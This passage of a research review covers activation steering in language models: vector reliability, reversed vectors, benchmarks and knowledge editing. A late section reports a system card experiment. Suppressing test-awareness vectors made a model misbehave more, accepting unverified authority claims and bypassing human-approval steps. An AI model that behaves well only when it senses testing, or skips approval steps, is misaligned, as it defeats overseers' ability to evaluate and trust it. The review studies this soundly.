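Here m₊ and m₋ are the average positions of the positive and negative states along the vector, and s₊ and s₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1, a standard deviation of 0.5 in both groups gives d' = 4, and the groups barely overlap. A standard deviation of 2 in both groups gives d' = 1, and they overlap heavily.

Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement and higher separation both went with larger average effects and fewer questions where the vector pushed the model's answer the wrong way. A researcher can calculate agreement and separation from the training examples before generating any text. For most behaviours, a vector made from 150 pairs of examples had a cosine above 0.95 with one made from 500 pairs, but behaviours with low agreement needed more pairs to produce a stable vector.

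Vector length may explain part of the link with effect size. In the example above, every difference has length 1, but the average of the two that agree has length 0.95, while the average of the two that conflict has length 0.32. Adding each vector at strength 1 therefore moves the hidden state about three times as far for the first behaviour. But length is a poor explanation for the share of questions that move the wrong way, because shortening a small shift weakens its effect without reversing it.

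Braun and colleagues conclude that steering is unreliable when a linear direction cannot approximate how the model represents the behaviour. Scattered differences fit that explanation, but they could also come from a dataset that puts several distinct behaviours under one label. The evidence comes from one 2023 model choosing between two given answers, and Braun and colleagues are unsure whether their conclusion extends to edits that multiply the hidden state by a matrix.

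Bas and Novak (2025) reported no link between vector separation and success across 50 behaviours. This contradicts Braun's result only if "separation" and "success" mean the same thing in both papers. Braun's measure of separation, d', includes the spread within each group, unlike the plain distance between averages. Success in Braun's tests is a shift between two prepared answers. In free-form text, success also depends on how strongly the model can be steered before its writing breaks down, which d' does not measure.

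### Vectors that detect a concept but reverse it

A vector can separate positive and negative examples of a concept almost perfectly and still steer the model away from that concept. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied the outputs of single attention heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B. They found mean-difference vectors that detected a concept well but weakened it when added and strengthened it when subtracted. One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen ranked a positive example above a negative one 97% of the time, but the model's preference for wealth-seeking answers fell steadily as the vector was added with greater strength.

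A head might be active when a concept is present because it counteracts that concept, though Torop and colleagues do not claim to know the cause. As a rough analogy, a hot radiator is a good sign of cold weather, but turning one on warms the room.

These vectors differ from the unreliable ones that Braun and colleagues studied, because their average effect is reversed and changing the sign corrects it. Torop and colleagues found three strongly reversed vectors for each of the 15 combinations of model and concept they tested. They searched for the strongest cases, so the results don't show how common such vectors are.

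They also devised a way to spot reversed vectors without generating any text. They add the vector at one head and check the outputs of later heads that also detect the concept. If those outputs move away from the concept on average, the vector is probably reversed. This test correctly classified 82% of a set of 90 vectors, half of which were reversed.

The test improved Inference-Time Intervention, a 2023 method that selects the attention heads that best detect a concept and pushes them all towards it. Reversing the push at the heads that failed the test gave better control of free-form answers in 27 of 30 experiments, with gains from 0.9% to 138%. The other three experiments all used Qwen.

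### Predicting success on a single request

Agreement and separation describe a whole behaviour, so an operator cannot use them to predict which requests will fail. Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, tried to predict this from the first few tokens of an answer. They steered three chat models with 1.7 to 3 billion parameters towards 150 concepts, using 50 prompts and many steering strengths, and generated 1.4 million answers. They used a language model to classify each edit as successful, too weak to bring in the concept, or so strong that the answer no longer made sense.

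Only 11% to 23% of answers succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector, partly because the tests included strengths that were bound to fail. Surface features such as emojis or capital letters succeeded 7% to 15% of the time, compared with 13% to 30% for broader concepts such as giving a warning or taking on a persona. Xu and colleagues' benchmark had shown a similar weakness with exact wording. The range of strengths that worked also varied widely between concepts, and somewhat less between prompts.

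To predict the outcome of an edit, Fan and colleagues generate six tokens with the edit on, then run the same text through the model with it off. Because the text is identical, any difference between the hidden states comes from the edit. A classifier made of decision trees then makes the prediction from the direction and size of these differences at several layers.

For mean-difference vectors, the classifier's macro-F1 score was about 0.8 on new prompts with concepts from its training data and about 0.7 on 30 new concepts. Macro-F1 gives the three outcomes equal weight, and a perfect score is 1. The classifier correctly identified 87% to 93% of the edits that were too strong, but misclassified 20% to 37% of successful edits as too weak. The direction in which the hidden states moved predicted the outcome better than the distance they moved.

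The classifier reduces the computation needed to choose a separate strength for each request. Fan and colleagues tried up to 20 strengths in order of predicted success and stopped at the first that worked. This succeeded about 98% as often as trying every strength and generated about 11% as many tokens. The search still needs a judge to check each finished answer, so it does not make unchecked answers safe to use.

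### New wording and new problems

*RealControlBench* (Cai, Hu and colleagues, October 2026) is the broadest test of how widely the effects hold. It compares prompting with six kinds of edit on Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B. The tests cover formatting rules, decisions about tool use, mathematical accuracy, the length of written reasoning and recognition of unsafe commands.

The edits add directions from mean difference, a probe, PCA of the hidden states, PCA of the differences between paired states, sparse-autoencoder features (Gemma only) and Inference-Time Intervention.

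Cai and colleagues built vectors for the formatting rules by comparing hidden states on 100 questions with and without an instruction such as "Answer in lowercase". They then applied each vector to 200 new questions that did not contain the instruction. An answer counted as a success if it followed the rule, made sense and addressed the question. The table gives the success rate of the best edit for each rule. Prompting scored between 86% and 97.5% in every case.

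| Rule | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All lowercase | 89.5 | 82.5 | 89 |
| One sentence | 71 | 29 | 13 |
| No commas | 31 | 33 | 63.5 |
| End with a question | 15.5 | 3.5 | 6 |
| End with "Hope this helps!" | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These rates overstate how well the edits work, because Cai and colleagues chose each layer and strength on the same 200 questions they used to measure the rates. Even so, no edit made Qwen end with a question more often than the 16% of the time it did so unedited. The edits did worst on the two rules about the end of the answer, where a fixed vector is again a poor fit because it applies the same push throughout.

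For the last rule, detection again did not give control. On 40 validation examples from Qwen, 650 of the 1,152 attention heads perfectly distinguished prompts with the "Hope this helps!" instruction from prompts without it, but pushing 48 of the best heads never produced the sentence. The heads may have reflected only the wording of the instruction, not whatever makes the model follow it.

The mathematics test measures whether a gain on one set of problems carries over to others. Cai and colleagues built vectors from 160 problems in the MATH500 collection by comparing correct solutions from GPT-5.1 with the model's own. They chose settings on another 60 problems, then used those settings unchanged on the remaining 280 and on two sets of competition problems, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. The table gives the number of problems solved, converted from their percentages.

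| Method | Qwen, MATH500 (of 280) | Qwen, AMC (of 40) | Qwen, AIME (of 30) | Llama, MATH500 | Llama, AMC | Llama, AIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 228 | 24 | 3 | 136 | 10 | 2 |
| Prompting | 222 | 23 | 6 | 146 | 9 | 2 |
| Mean difference | 235 | 24 | 3 | 129 | 12 | 3 |
| PCA of states | 235 | 24 | 7 | 137 | 11 | 3 |
| PCA of differences | 232 | 24 | 8 | 139 | 14 | 1 |
| Probe | 236 | 24 | 5 | 145 | 11 | 1 |
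| Inference-Time Intervention | 233 | 23 | 7 | 133 | 12 | 1 |

Qwen solved a few more MATH500 problems with every edit. No edit helped it solve more AMC problems, but four of the five helped it solve more from AIME, the harder competition. With the mean-difference vector, Llama solved seven fewer MATH500 problems but two more from AMC and one more from AIME. On Gemma, no edit changed any result by more than a few problems. The changes are so small, and the problems so few, that these results give little evidence about whether gains carry over.

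The test of reasoning length gave clearer differences. Prompting Qwen to be brief shortened its reasoning by 41.5% and lowered its accuracy from 80.6% to 77.0%. The edits shortened Qwen's reasoning by at most 3.2% and barely changed its accuracy. On Llama, a probe vector built from the same 64 pairs of solutions shortened the reasoning by 22.8% but lowered accuracy from 50.6% to 33.8%.

### The same method on other models

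An operator cannot normally copy a vector from one model to an unrelated one, because the coordinates of their hidden states have different meanings. The method for making the vector might still work on other models. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had tried these methods on only a few models.

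The first method, DoLa, aims to make answers more factual. It compares the token probabilities at the last layer with those an earlier layer would give, and favours tokens whose probability has risen. This changes the output probabilities rather than the hidden states, so it isn't strictly an activation edit. On the original 7-billion-parameter Llama, DoLa raised accuracy on multiple-choice TruthfulQA questions from 26% to 32%. Only one other of the ten models that Da Silva and colleagues tested improved on this measure. Five stayed the same and three got worse, even with the best settings they tried for each.

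DoLa relies on factual knowledge building up gradually across layers. In the models Da Silva and colleagues examined, the probabilities of correct and incorrect answers instead rose sharply at the same layer, so comparing that layer with an earlier one gives little information about which answer is correct.

Function vectors and task vectors both stand in for the worked examples in a prompt. To make a function vector, researchers average each selected attention head's output over many prompts with examples, then sum the averages. They add this vector to the hidden state of a prompt without examples. A task vector is a hidden state taken from a prompt with examples, and researchers use it to replace the corresponding state in a prompt without them.

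Da Silva and colleagues tested both on 11 simple tasks, such as giving antonyms, naming capitals and translating words. They measured how much each vector could recover of the accuracy the model reaches when given five worked examples. The table shows the share of model and task combinations that passed each level of recovery.

| Accuracy recovered | Function vector, default settings | Function vector, best settings | Task vector, best layer |
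|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 47% | 76% | 69% |
| 75% | 37% | 68% | 54% |
| 90% | 20% | 52% | 35% |
| 100% | 12% | 28% | 16% |

The last two columns are optimistic because they use the best-scoring settings for each case. Function vectors with default settings recovered 90% of the accuracy in only a fifth of cases, so an operator would have to tune the settings for each new model.

Function vectors also rest on the assumption that a few heads carry out the task. When a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model had to name capitals, the vector had little effect until it included 128 heads, a tenth of the total, and it kept improving up to 512. Task vectors were more dependable in large models and worked fairly well in all seven with at least 13 billion parameters. Da Silva and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' designs and training but found no clear pattern. The most direct test would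 be to train models that differ in only one respect, but they lacked the resources to do so.

### From single answers to long tasks

In long tasks, the right action can change from one step to the next. RealControlBench tests this with software tools, such as one that sets the volume of a speaker. The model has to call the tool if it has the information it needs, ask the user for any that is missing, or explain that no available tool can do the job.

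In 400 of the 600 requests of this kind, the user then supplies the missing information or tool, and the model should make the call. A follow-up counts as a success only if the model gets both steps right. Another test uses 600 longer conversations in which the tools actually run and early results affect later steps. The table gives success rates in percent, with the best edit chosen separately for each row.

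| Model and test | No edit | Prompting | Best edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, first decision | 32.00 | 40.50 | 42.00 |
| Qwen3-8B, follow-up | 13.00 | 24.50 | 18.25 |
| Qwen3-8B, long conversation | 8.33 | 9.50 | 10.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, first decision | 25.67 | 41.00 | 29.17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, follow-up | 2.00 | 20.75 | 4.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, long conversation | 3.00 | 4.67 | 7.00 |
| Gemma-2-9B, first decision | 38.67 | 65.67 | 46.33 |
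| Gemma-2-9B, follow-up | 20.50 | 45.25 | 26.50 |
| Gemma-2-9B, long conversation | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.17 |

Of the edits tested on Qwen, the vector from PCA of the hidden states made the most correct first decisions, with 42.00% against 40.50% for prompting, a difference of nine requests. But it completed only 16.25% of the follow-ups, against 24.50% for prompting, or 33 fewer. One likely reason is that the vector stays on throughout. Pushing the model towards asking for information may help at first, but it hinders the model once the user has answered and it should act.

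In the long conversations, the best edit beat prompting on all three models, by 14 conversations out of 600 on Llama, six on Qwen and one on Gemma. Choosing the best of several edits after seeing the results makes such small leads more likely. Every method failed in about 90% or more of the conversations, so these results are weak evidence about steering more capable agents, which can finish such tasks.

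In the safety test, the model sees a command that an agent is about to run, along with the task and the earlier steps, and has to label the command safe or unsafe. Every method did worse than a model that always answered "safe", which would have been right 65% of the time on the Qwen test, 86% on Gemma's and 75% on Llama's. The best edit was slightly more accurate than prompting on Qwen (48% to 47%) and Gemma (51% to 49%), but prompting was more accurate on Llama (51% to 46%).

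On Qwen and Gemma, all the methods labelled every command from a harmful task as unsafe, including harmless steps. The edits that raised accuracy did so by reducing false alarms on ordinary tasks. They did not help the model tell safe steps from dangerous ones within a harmful task.

RealControlBench includes only edits that add fixed directions, so it does not show whether nonlinear or input-dependent edits would do better. SteerScope's mixed results in other languages do not show this either.

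A theorem by Cai and colleagues gives one reason to try edits that vary with the input. It covers a single input and a prompt whose only effect is a small shift in one hidden state. They prove that the best vector of the same length as that shift, under the same limit on side effects, raises the target behaviour at least as much as the prompt, up to a small error. But the best vector may differ between inputs. A real prompt also changes the hidden states of other tokens, and an edit to one state cannot always reproduce those changes.

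## Can an edit add knowledge or skill?

Most of the tests so far asked models for things they could probably already do, such as writing in a given style or answering familiar kinds of questions. Developers also use training to teach models something new, and Turner and colleagues doubted from the start that an edit could do that.

Editing can have three distinct goals. The first is to bring out an ability the model has but isn't using, as when a model that knows French starts to answer in French. The second is to supply a fact the model lacks, such as a new employee's telephone number. The third is to build a skill the model lacks, such as applying a rule that appears nowhere in its training data.

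Performance on new examples helps to show whether an edit supplies facts, draws on an ability the model already has, or teaches a new skill. An edit that supplies facts will work only for the facts in its training data, since nobody can work out a telephone number, for example, from other people's numbers. An ability the model already has should carry over to new examples after a little training, while a new skill will usually take much more. The surest way to know that a model lacks a fact or skill is to generate that fact or skill at random, but few researchers have done so.

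### People the model already knows

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. For steering, they computed each mean-difference vector from 200 examples and added it at layer 15, at strengths from 1 to 20. For prompting, they just told the model who to be before asking the question. GPT-4.1 scored from 0 to 100 how clearly the answers showed each behaviour.

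| Type of behaviour | Example | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | Extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | Deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Familiar characters | Pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but struggles to inject knowledge. Their scores for public figures don't test the claim about knowledge. The same model scored 89.1 when a prompt told it to be one of these people, so it already knew enough to imitate them, and the steering vectors failed to bring that knowledge out. Bas and Novak name fine-tuning as a third method but report no results for it, so their work doesn't show whether training would have done better.

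The failure may also be specific to these vectors. Averaging hidden states over many questions probably keeps the tone that Curie's answers share and cancels the facts that differ between them. Bas and Novak edited only one layer, and they acknowledge that other layers might suit other behaviours. Steering also cut average relevance to 44, compared with about 80 for prompting, and a model that doesn't address the question is unlikely to imitate anyone well.

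Training the vectors can give a different result from computing them from hidden states. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*, trained one vector per layer to make 18 models answer like a pirate. They scored how far the vectors moved the wording from that of the unedited model, set at zero, towards that of a model prompted to be a pirate. The trained vectors scored 0.29, while the best vectors computed from hidden states scored −0.05. A fixed vector can therefore bring out some of the character, but the usual methods may not find it.

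*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) looks at the same issue with function vectors, which stand in for the worked examples in a prompt. Across 12 simple tasks and six models, the vectors worked best on tasks the model already did well without examples, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.87. The paper takes this as confirmation that the vectors redirect existing abilities. But researchers compute function vectors from the model's own processing of a task, so the vectors were unlikely to contain a skill the model lacked.

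### Mathematical reasoning

A trained vector could contain something new, because training sets its numbers to whatever improves the results. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* reports the best-known test, which used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer while the model's weights stayed frozen. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and training made the correct ones more likely. The researchers also used the same reinforcement learning with LoRA and full fine-tuning.

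The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over eight attempts at each problem. GSM8K contains school-level word problems, and MATH contains harder competition problems. Each model was trained and tested on separate problems from the same dataset.

| Collection and model | No training | Full fine-tuning | Vectors | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.63 | 78.91 | 73.84 | 76.49 |
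| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 29.26 | 86.49 | 79.89 | 85.41 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 1.08 | 76.49 | 70.36 | 74.24 |
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 66.03 | 87.22 | 87.22 | 85.41 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.51 | 44.48 | 51.39 | 53.68 |
| MATH, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 28.73 | 70.44 | 65.27 | 69.35 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.76 | 27.39 | 22.05 | 24.32 |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 32.51 | 52.39 | 50.81 | 50.40 |

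The vectors produced most of the gain from full fine-tuning in every row. They matched full fine-tuning on GSM8K with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (both 87.22%), beat it in one row, and fell short by 1.6 to 6.6 points in the other six. The largest gap was with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (79.89% against 86.49%). LoRA closed 43% to 84% of each of the five largest gaps.

The researchers infer that the models could already reason this way and that reinforcement learning only strengthened the skill. They argue that a vector can only amplify features the network already has, so if vectors nearly match full fine-tuning, full fine-tuning needed few new features. They acknowledge that this limit on vectors is an assumption. The accuracy scores cannot confirm it, and Gröger and colleagues have since shown that it is false in general by storing random facts in vectors.

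The conclusion may still be right about mathematics. The starting score of 0.63% may understate the model's skill, because the test accepts an answer only if the model puts it in a marked box, which a model without instruction training may rarely do. Vectors trained on GSM8K also raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score on MATH from 1.51% to 48.69%, almost as much as vectors trained on MATH itself did. GSM8K's school-level problems can't have taught the model much of the competition mathematics in MATH, so most of the gain probably came from something more general, such as working in steps and boxing the answer.

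A follow-up, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues, 2026), gives more direct evidence. It compared vectors trained in one layer at a time with vectors trained in every layer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy across six sets of mathematics problems was 14.3% without an edit, 40.1% with a vector in the best single layer, 42.9% with vectors in every layer and 43.8% after full fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average rose from 11.7% to 25.8% with vectors in every layer and to 26.4% after full fine-tuning.

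A vector in Qwen's last layer alone raised the score to 29.4%, mainly by making answers start with "To". When Sinii and colleagues removed the vector and added "To" to the end of each prompt instead, accuracy rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. Adding this word teaches the model no mathematics, so it must already have been able to solve these extra problems.

The scores also depend on how the model picks its words. Those above come from sampling, in which the model sometimes picks an unlikely token. Always picking the most likely token raised the unedited model's score from 14.3% to 24.8%, and adding "To" raised it by another 10 to 11 points, to about 35%. Together, these two changes took the model roughly 70% of the way to the fully fine-tuned model's sampled score without any training, although the researchers knew which word to add only because they had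 trained the vector. On Llama, the equivalent word was "Step", and the effect was smaller.

Trained vectors also do well on more ordinary tasks. On 17 tasks, including classifying news articles and answering science questions, Gröger and colleagues report average accuracies of 62.0% for the unedited models, 74.6% with one vector per layer and 74.5% with LoRA. Full fine-tuning reached 71.8%, but it had the same 500 training steps as LoRA and might have improved with more. Of the questions that either the vectors or LoRA newly got right, the other method typically got 82% right too, compared with 51% expected by chance. We would expect this overlap if both methods bring out the same existing knowledge.

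### How many facts fit in a vector

Vectors have enough bits to store thousands of new facts. A vector of 4,096 numbers at 16 bits each holds 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 bits, and a vector in each of 32 layers gives 2,097,152 bits. If each fact takes 20 bits, enough to pick one answer out of about a million, then 10,000 facts take 200,000 bits. That is too much for a single vector but about a tenth of what all 32 can hold.

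Raw size is therefore not the whole obstacle. A fixed vector adds the same numbers whatever the question, so the frozen layers above it have to turn the same addition into a different answer each time. For a small vector b, the score of the right answer to question i changes by about

Jᵢ · b

where Jᵢ lists how sensitive that score is to each number in the hidden state. If J₁ = (1, 0) and J₂ = (0, 1), then b = (5, −3) raises one score by 5 and lowers the other by 3, so the two numbers in b control two answers independently. But if J₁ and J₂ are both (1, 0), any b changes both scores equally, and its second number is wasted. The number of facts that fit depends on how differently the frozen network responds to different questions, and training the vector doesn't change the network. LoRA has an advantage here because what it adds already varies with the question.

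Gröger and colleagues measured how much knowledge an edit can add, using tables of random pairs that no model could have known beforehand. With one vector per layer, models answered an average of 99 entries from a table of 100 and 216 from a table of 300, but only 115 from a table of 500. With the smallest LoRA, of rank 1, they answered 95% of the 500 entries.

That LoRA also had more than 25 times as many parameters, but the vectors had far more bits than the entries needed. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, they contain 43,008 numbers, or 688,128 bits at 16 bits each. Even at 20 bits per entry, 200 entries would take 4,000 bits, less than 1% of the total.

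Another experiment supports the explanation that selection is the bottleneck. Gröger and colleagues took a trained LoRA and replaced what it added at each weight matrix with a constant, the average of those additions over many inputs. This constant version kept 76% of LoRA's gain on tables of 100 entries but only 14% on tables of 500. For the larger tables, LoRA relied on adding different things for different questions.

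These vectors stored facts without learning a rule that could predict others. In one test, the model had to answer with the random word assigned to the first letter of the input. After training on eight of the 26 letters, models with the vectors answered 28% of prompts correctly for those letters and 0.1% for the other 18. LoRA scored 48% and 0%. By contrast, training on a few examples of abilities the model already had, such as answering in French or like a pirate, improved its responses to new requests. Training on 32 examples gave 83% of the improvement from training on 80.

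Even when the vectors supply the facts, the model uses its own abilities to look them up. Gröger and colleagues trained 24 sets of vectors on different tables and averaged them, which kept mostly what the tables had in common. They trained another set on the entries of one new table. Models given only the averaged vectors invented an entry 98% of the time, and models given only the new set wrote ordinary text. When given both, the models returned real entries from whichever table the new set was trained on.

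Facts in ordinary prose are harder to store. Gröger and colleagues trained vectors and LoRAs on 30 documents from each of two reading-comprehension collections, then asked questions without showing the document. On SQuAD, the vectors recovered 56% of the improvement gained by putting the document in the prompt, and LoRA recovered 61%. On CoQA, which consists of conversations about a text, the vectors recovered 13% and LoRA 17%. The vectors came close to LoRA, but putting a new document in the prompt works better than either method.

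### Choosing where the fact applies

An edit can avoid much of the selection problem if the operator decides when to apply it, as Wang and colleagues did with their code names for cities and mathematical functions. Each new fact links an unfamiliar name to a familiar city or function. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector points to a concept the model already represents, so the model can use what it has already learned about that concept.

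*Fusion Steering* (Chang, 2025) builds a separate edit for each question from the hidden states the model produces when it reads a reference text that includes the correct answer. Such an edit could supply a fact the model lacks, but only if the operator already knows the answer, in which case they could put the same text in the prompt.

Correcting one fact without disturbing others is also hard. *Unlocking Efficient, Scalable, and Continual Knowledge Editing with Basis-Level Representation Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives a proof that the linear edits in ReFT inevitably disturb some unrelated knowledge. A simpler argument illustrates the problem. A linear edit that leaves two hidden states unchanged also leaves every state on the line between them unchanged. In two dimensions, a linear edit that leaves three states unchanged leaves every state unchanged, unless the three lie on one line. In 4,096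 dimensions, keeping the states for 4,097 facts exactly unchanged could rule out any correction.

The problem is less severe in practice because small changes to a hidden state can leave the fact intact. The proof shows that some damage must occur, but not that it must be large. The paper's remedy is to vary how strongly the edit uses its learned directions for different inputs.

### Skills the model lacks

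*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested a new skill by having a language model predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, which turns four whole numbers into four others. The test is clean because no training text could have contained this function. Before training, only 0.1% of the model's answers were even in the right format.

They trained a LoRA on 50,000 examples. Separately, they trained a single vector, which they added at the best layer and only at the last token of the prompt. They measured success with R², the share of the variation in the correct outputs that the predictions explain. A perfect score is 1, and always answering with the average scores 0. On new inputs, LoRA scored 0.92 and the vector 0.39. A simple linear formula fitted to the same data scored 0.27, so the vector picked up a little of the function's nonlinear part.

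The vector did much worse when the questions changed slightly. When Dubiński and colleagues added 0.5 to every input, its score fell to 0.11, although so small a change should hardly affect the correct outputs for inputs between −50 and 50. The vector had probably learned to respond to the tokens for whole numbers rather than to their values. With the numbers written as English words, it scored −0.13, worse than always answering with the average, while LoRA scored 0.49. Limited storage does not explain these failures, because the random network has only 420 parameters, fewer than the number of values in one hidden state.

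They also tested counting letters in a list of words, which the model could do, but badly. It was right 27.3% of the time without help and 29.8% with the best written instruction. The vector raised its accuracy to 48.8%, and two versions of LoRA raised it to 95.2% and 97.6%. The training examples had counts from 0 to 10, and the model with the vector got nothing right on counts from 11 to 15. Both comparisons favour LoRA, which could change every layer, while the vector acted at one token in one layer.

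Gröger and colleagues made a more even comparison, with a vector in every layer. The models had to apply rules that assign one of three answers to a list of made-up words. Before training, the researchers checked whether a linear probe could find the correct answer in the unedited model's hidden states. The vectors learned the rules for which the probe succeeded, such as those based on the first letter, and scored 70% to 100%. On the other rules, the vectors stayed near the 33% expected from guessing.

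One rule on which the probe failed depended on the number of vowels. The vectors scored 37% and 36% on two models, while a large LoRA scored 55% and 52%. LoRA learned something that the vectors didn't, but it was still wrong almost half the time. Even when the probe fails, the model may encode the answer in a form that a linear probe can't read.

Few direct comparisons use material known to be new to the model, and these experiments with random tables and functions compare only fixed vectors with LoRA. They don't test full fine-tuning or edits such as LoReFT and FLAS, which might store more than a fixed vector because they can change the hidden state differently for different questions.

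Gröger and colleagues conclude that a fixed vector can activate only abilities the model already has. But a vector's failure is weak evidence that an ability is missing. The researchers trained LoRAs and vectors to make OLMo-2-7B answer in 42 non-Latin scripts, such as Thai. On a copy saved after 9 billion tokens of pretraining, the LoRAs produced 40 to 42 of the scripts and the vectors only 7 or 8. On a copy saved after 105 billion tokens, the vectors produced 38 to 41.

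They infer that the ability had not yet formed in the early copy. But each LoRA trained on only 160 questions, which is very little for learning a script from nothing. The early copy probably already had some ability to write these scripts, which LoRA could bring out but a fixed vector could not. The test checked only which script appeared, so the answers may not have made sense.

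## What evidence would support wider claims

Most of the evidence on both sides comes from open models with 1 to 14 billion parameters answering one short prompt at a time. Claims about larger models, longer tasks or editing in general need evidence that few researchers have collected.

### What researchers have tested

The table lists some of the main comparisons from 2025 and 2026, with the alternatives to editing in the last column.

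| Study | Models | What the edits had to change | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AxBench* | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 500 concepts in short answers | Prompting, LoRA, full fine-tuning (20 concepts) |
| *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* | Gemma-2 and Gemma-3, 2B to 27B | Concepts in short answers, resistance to attack | Prompting, LoRA |
| Bas and Novak | Llama-3.1-8B | 50 traits and characters | Prompting |
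| *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* | Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1, 1.5B to 8B | Accuracy in mathematics | LoRA, full fine-tuning |
| Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian | 13 models, 0.6B to 70B | Topic and tone of summaries | Prompting |
| Hsu and colleagues | Four models, up to 70B | 11 tasks, from tone to translation | LoRA |
| Adila and colleagues | Llama, Gemma and Qwen, 1B to 8B | Accuracy on reasoning tasks | LoRA, full fine-tuning |
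| *Does Steering Break Your Model?* | Gemma-2, 2B and 9B | 500 concepts in short answers | Prompting, LoRA, full fine-tuning (20 concepts) |
| Cai and colleagues | Qwen3, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2, 8B to 9B | Format, tool use, mathematics, safety | Prompting |

Studies of style and personality mostly compare hidden-state edits with prompting, while studies of reasoning compare edits with weight training. Only two of the nine studies include prompting, LoRA and full fine-tuning together. The 70-billion-parameter models tested are Llama models from 2024, which are far weaker than the best open-weight models of late 2026.

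Evaluations on long tasks are even rarer. Of the eight steering benchmarks that Cai and colleagues compare, only their own and one on the safety of coding agents evaluate an agent over a whole task.

### What developers report about their own models

Developers of closed models can edit hidden states that nobody else can see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, describes an experiment that used this access. A model may behave better when it recognises a safety test than it does in real use, so Anthropic's researchers weakened directions in the hidden states linked to recognising tests and checked whether the model behaved worse.

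The researchers made three vectors from contrasting prompts. The first came from a pair describing an assistant "undergoing testing" and one having a conversation. The second came from prompts about whether anyone monitors the output, and the third from prompts about agents that behave differently when observed. The researchers subtracted each vector at every layer, at a strength equal to 1% of the average hidden state's length in the middle layer. As controls, they used five vectors from irrelevant pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving one.

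Across 200 simulated scenarios, only the third vector had a clear effect. Subtracting it made the model mention less often that it might be in a test and raised its average misbehaviour score. The largest increases were in accepting claims of authority the model could not verify and in bypassing steps that required human approval.

This is weak evidence that the model misbehaved less because it recognised that it was being tested. Anthropic reports that the control vectors' effects on misbehaviour were "comparable or smaller", and five controls are too few to show how much an arbitrary vector can affect it. The researchers also favoured scenarios in which the model often mentioned being tested, so the size of the effect may differ in other situations.

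In a second experiment, researchers subtracted vectors for awareness of being graded from the model's hidden states while it wrote code. The model less often flagged minor decisions as judgement calls or said it was following instructions. Its solutions mostly stayed the same, which is consistent with findings in small models that vectors change the presentation of a response more easily than its substance.

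Anthropic had run similar tests in 2025, when its researchers steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with features from a sparse autoencoder, according to Hua in *tim hua s shortform*. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, quotes a later system card that reports modest increases in some kinds of misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with misuse. By contrast, the model internals section of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes reading hidden states but reports no steering.

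Anthropic also announced a use of steering in a public product. Willison (2026) quotes the first version of the Fable 5 card, which listed steering vectors among the ways to make the model less useful for building rival frontier models. These limits would "not be visible to the user". After a strong public reaction, Anthropic dropped the plan within 48 hours, according to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, and such requests now go visibly to a weaker model. The announcement suggests that Anthropic considered steering practical at that scale, but it doesn't show how well the vectors worked.

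Outsiders cannot repeat any of these experiments, because they receive only the model's text. They can't rebuild the vectors, try more controls or measure the effect on other abilities, and they would struggle to tell whether an edit is running. They therefore can't check Anthropic's claim, made without a reported measurement, that the loss of output quality in the first experiment was negligible. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from a research centre at Simula in Norway, reviewed the card's transparency and verifiability but was not meant to evaluate the models. Developers could help by letting selected outside researchers run their own vectors and controls.

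### Settings frozen before the final test

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) fixed every setting before the final test, because tuning an edit on its own test questions inflates its scores. The study used mean-difference vectors on Llama 2, Llama 3.1, Mistral and Qwen2.5 models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and covered the seven behaviours that Panickssery and colleagues had tested.

Raj split the examples of each behaviour into three sets. For sycophancy, Raj used 900 pairs to build the vector and 300 to choose the settings, and held out the other 300 until the end. Raj chose the layer where the vector could most shift the model's choice between two answers, counting both directions. Raj then chose the strength that gave the largest gain while keeping any loss of accuracy within a limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points.

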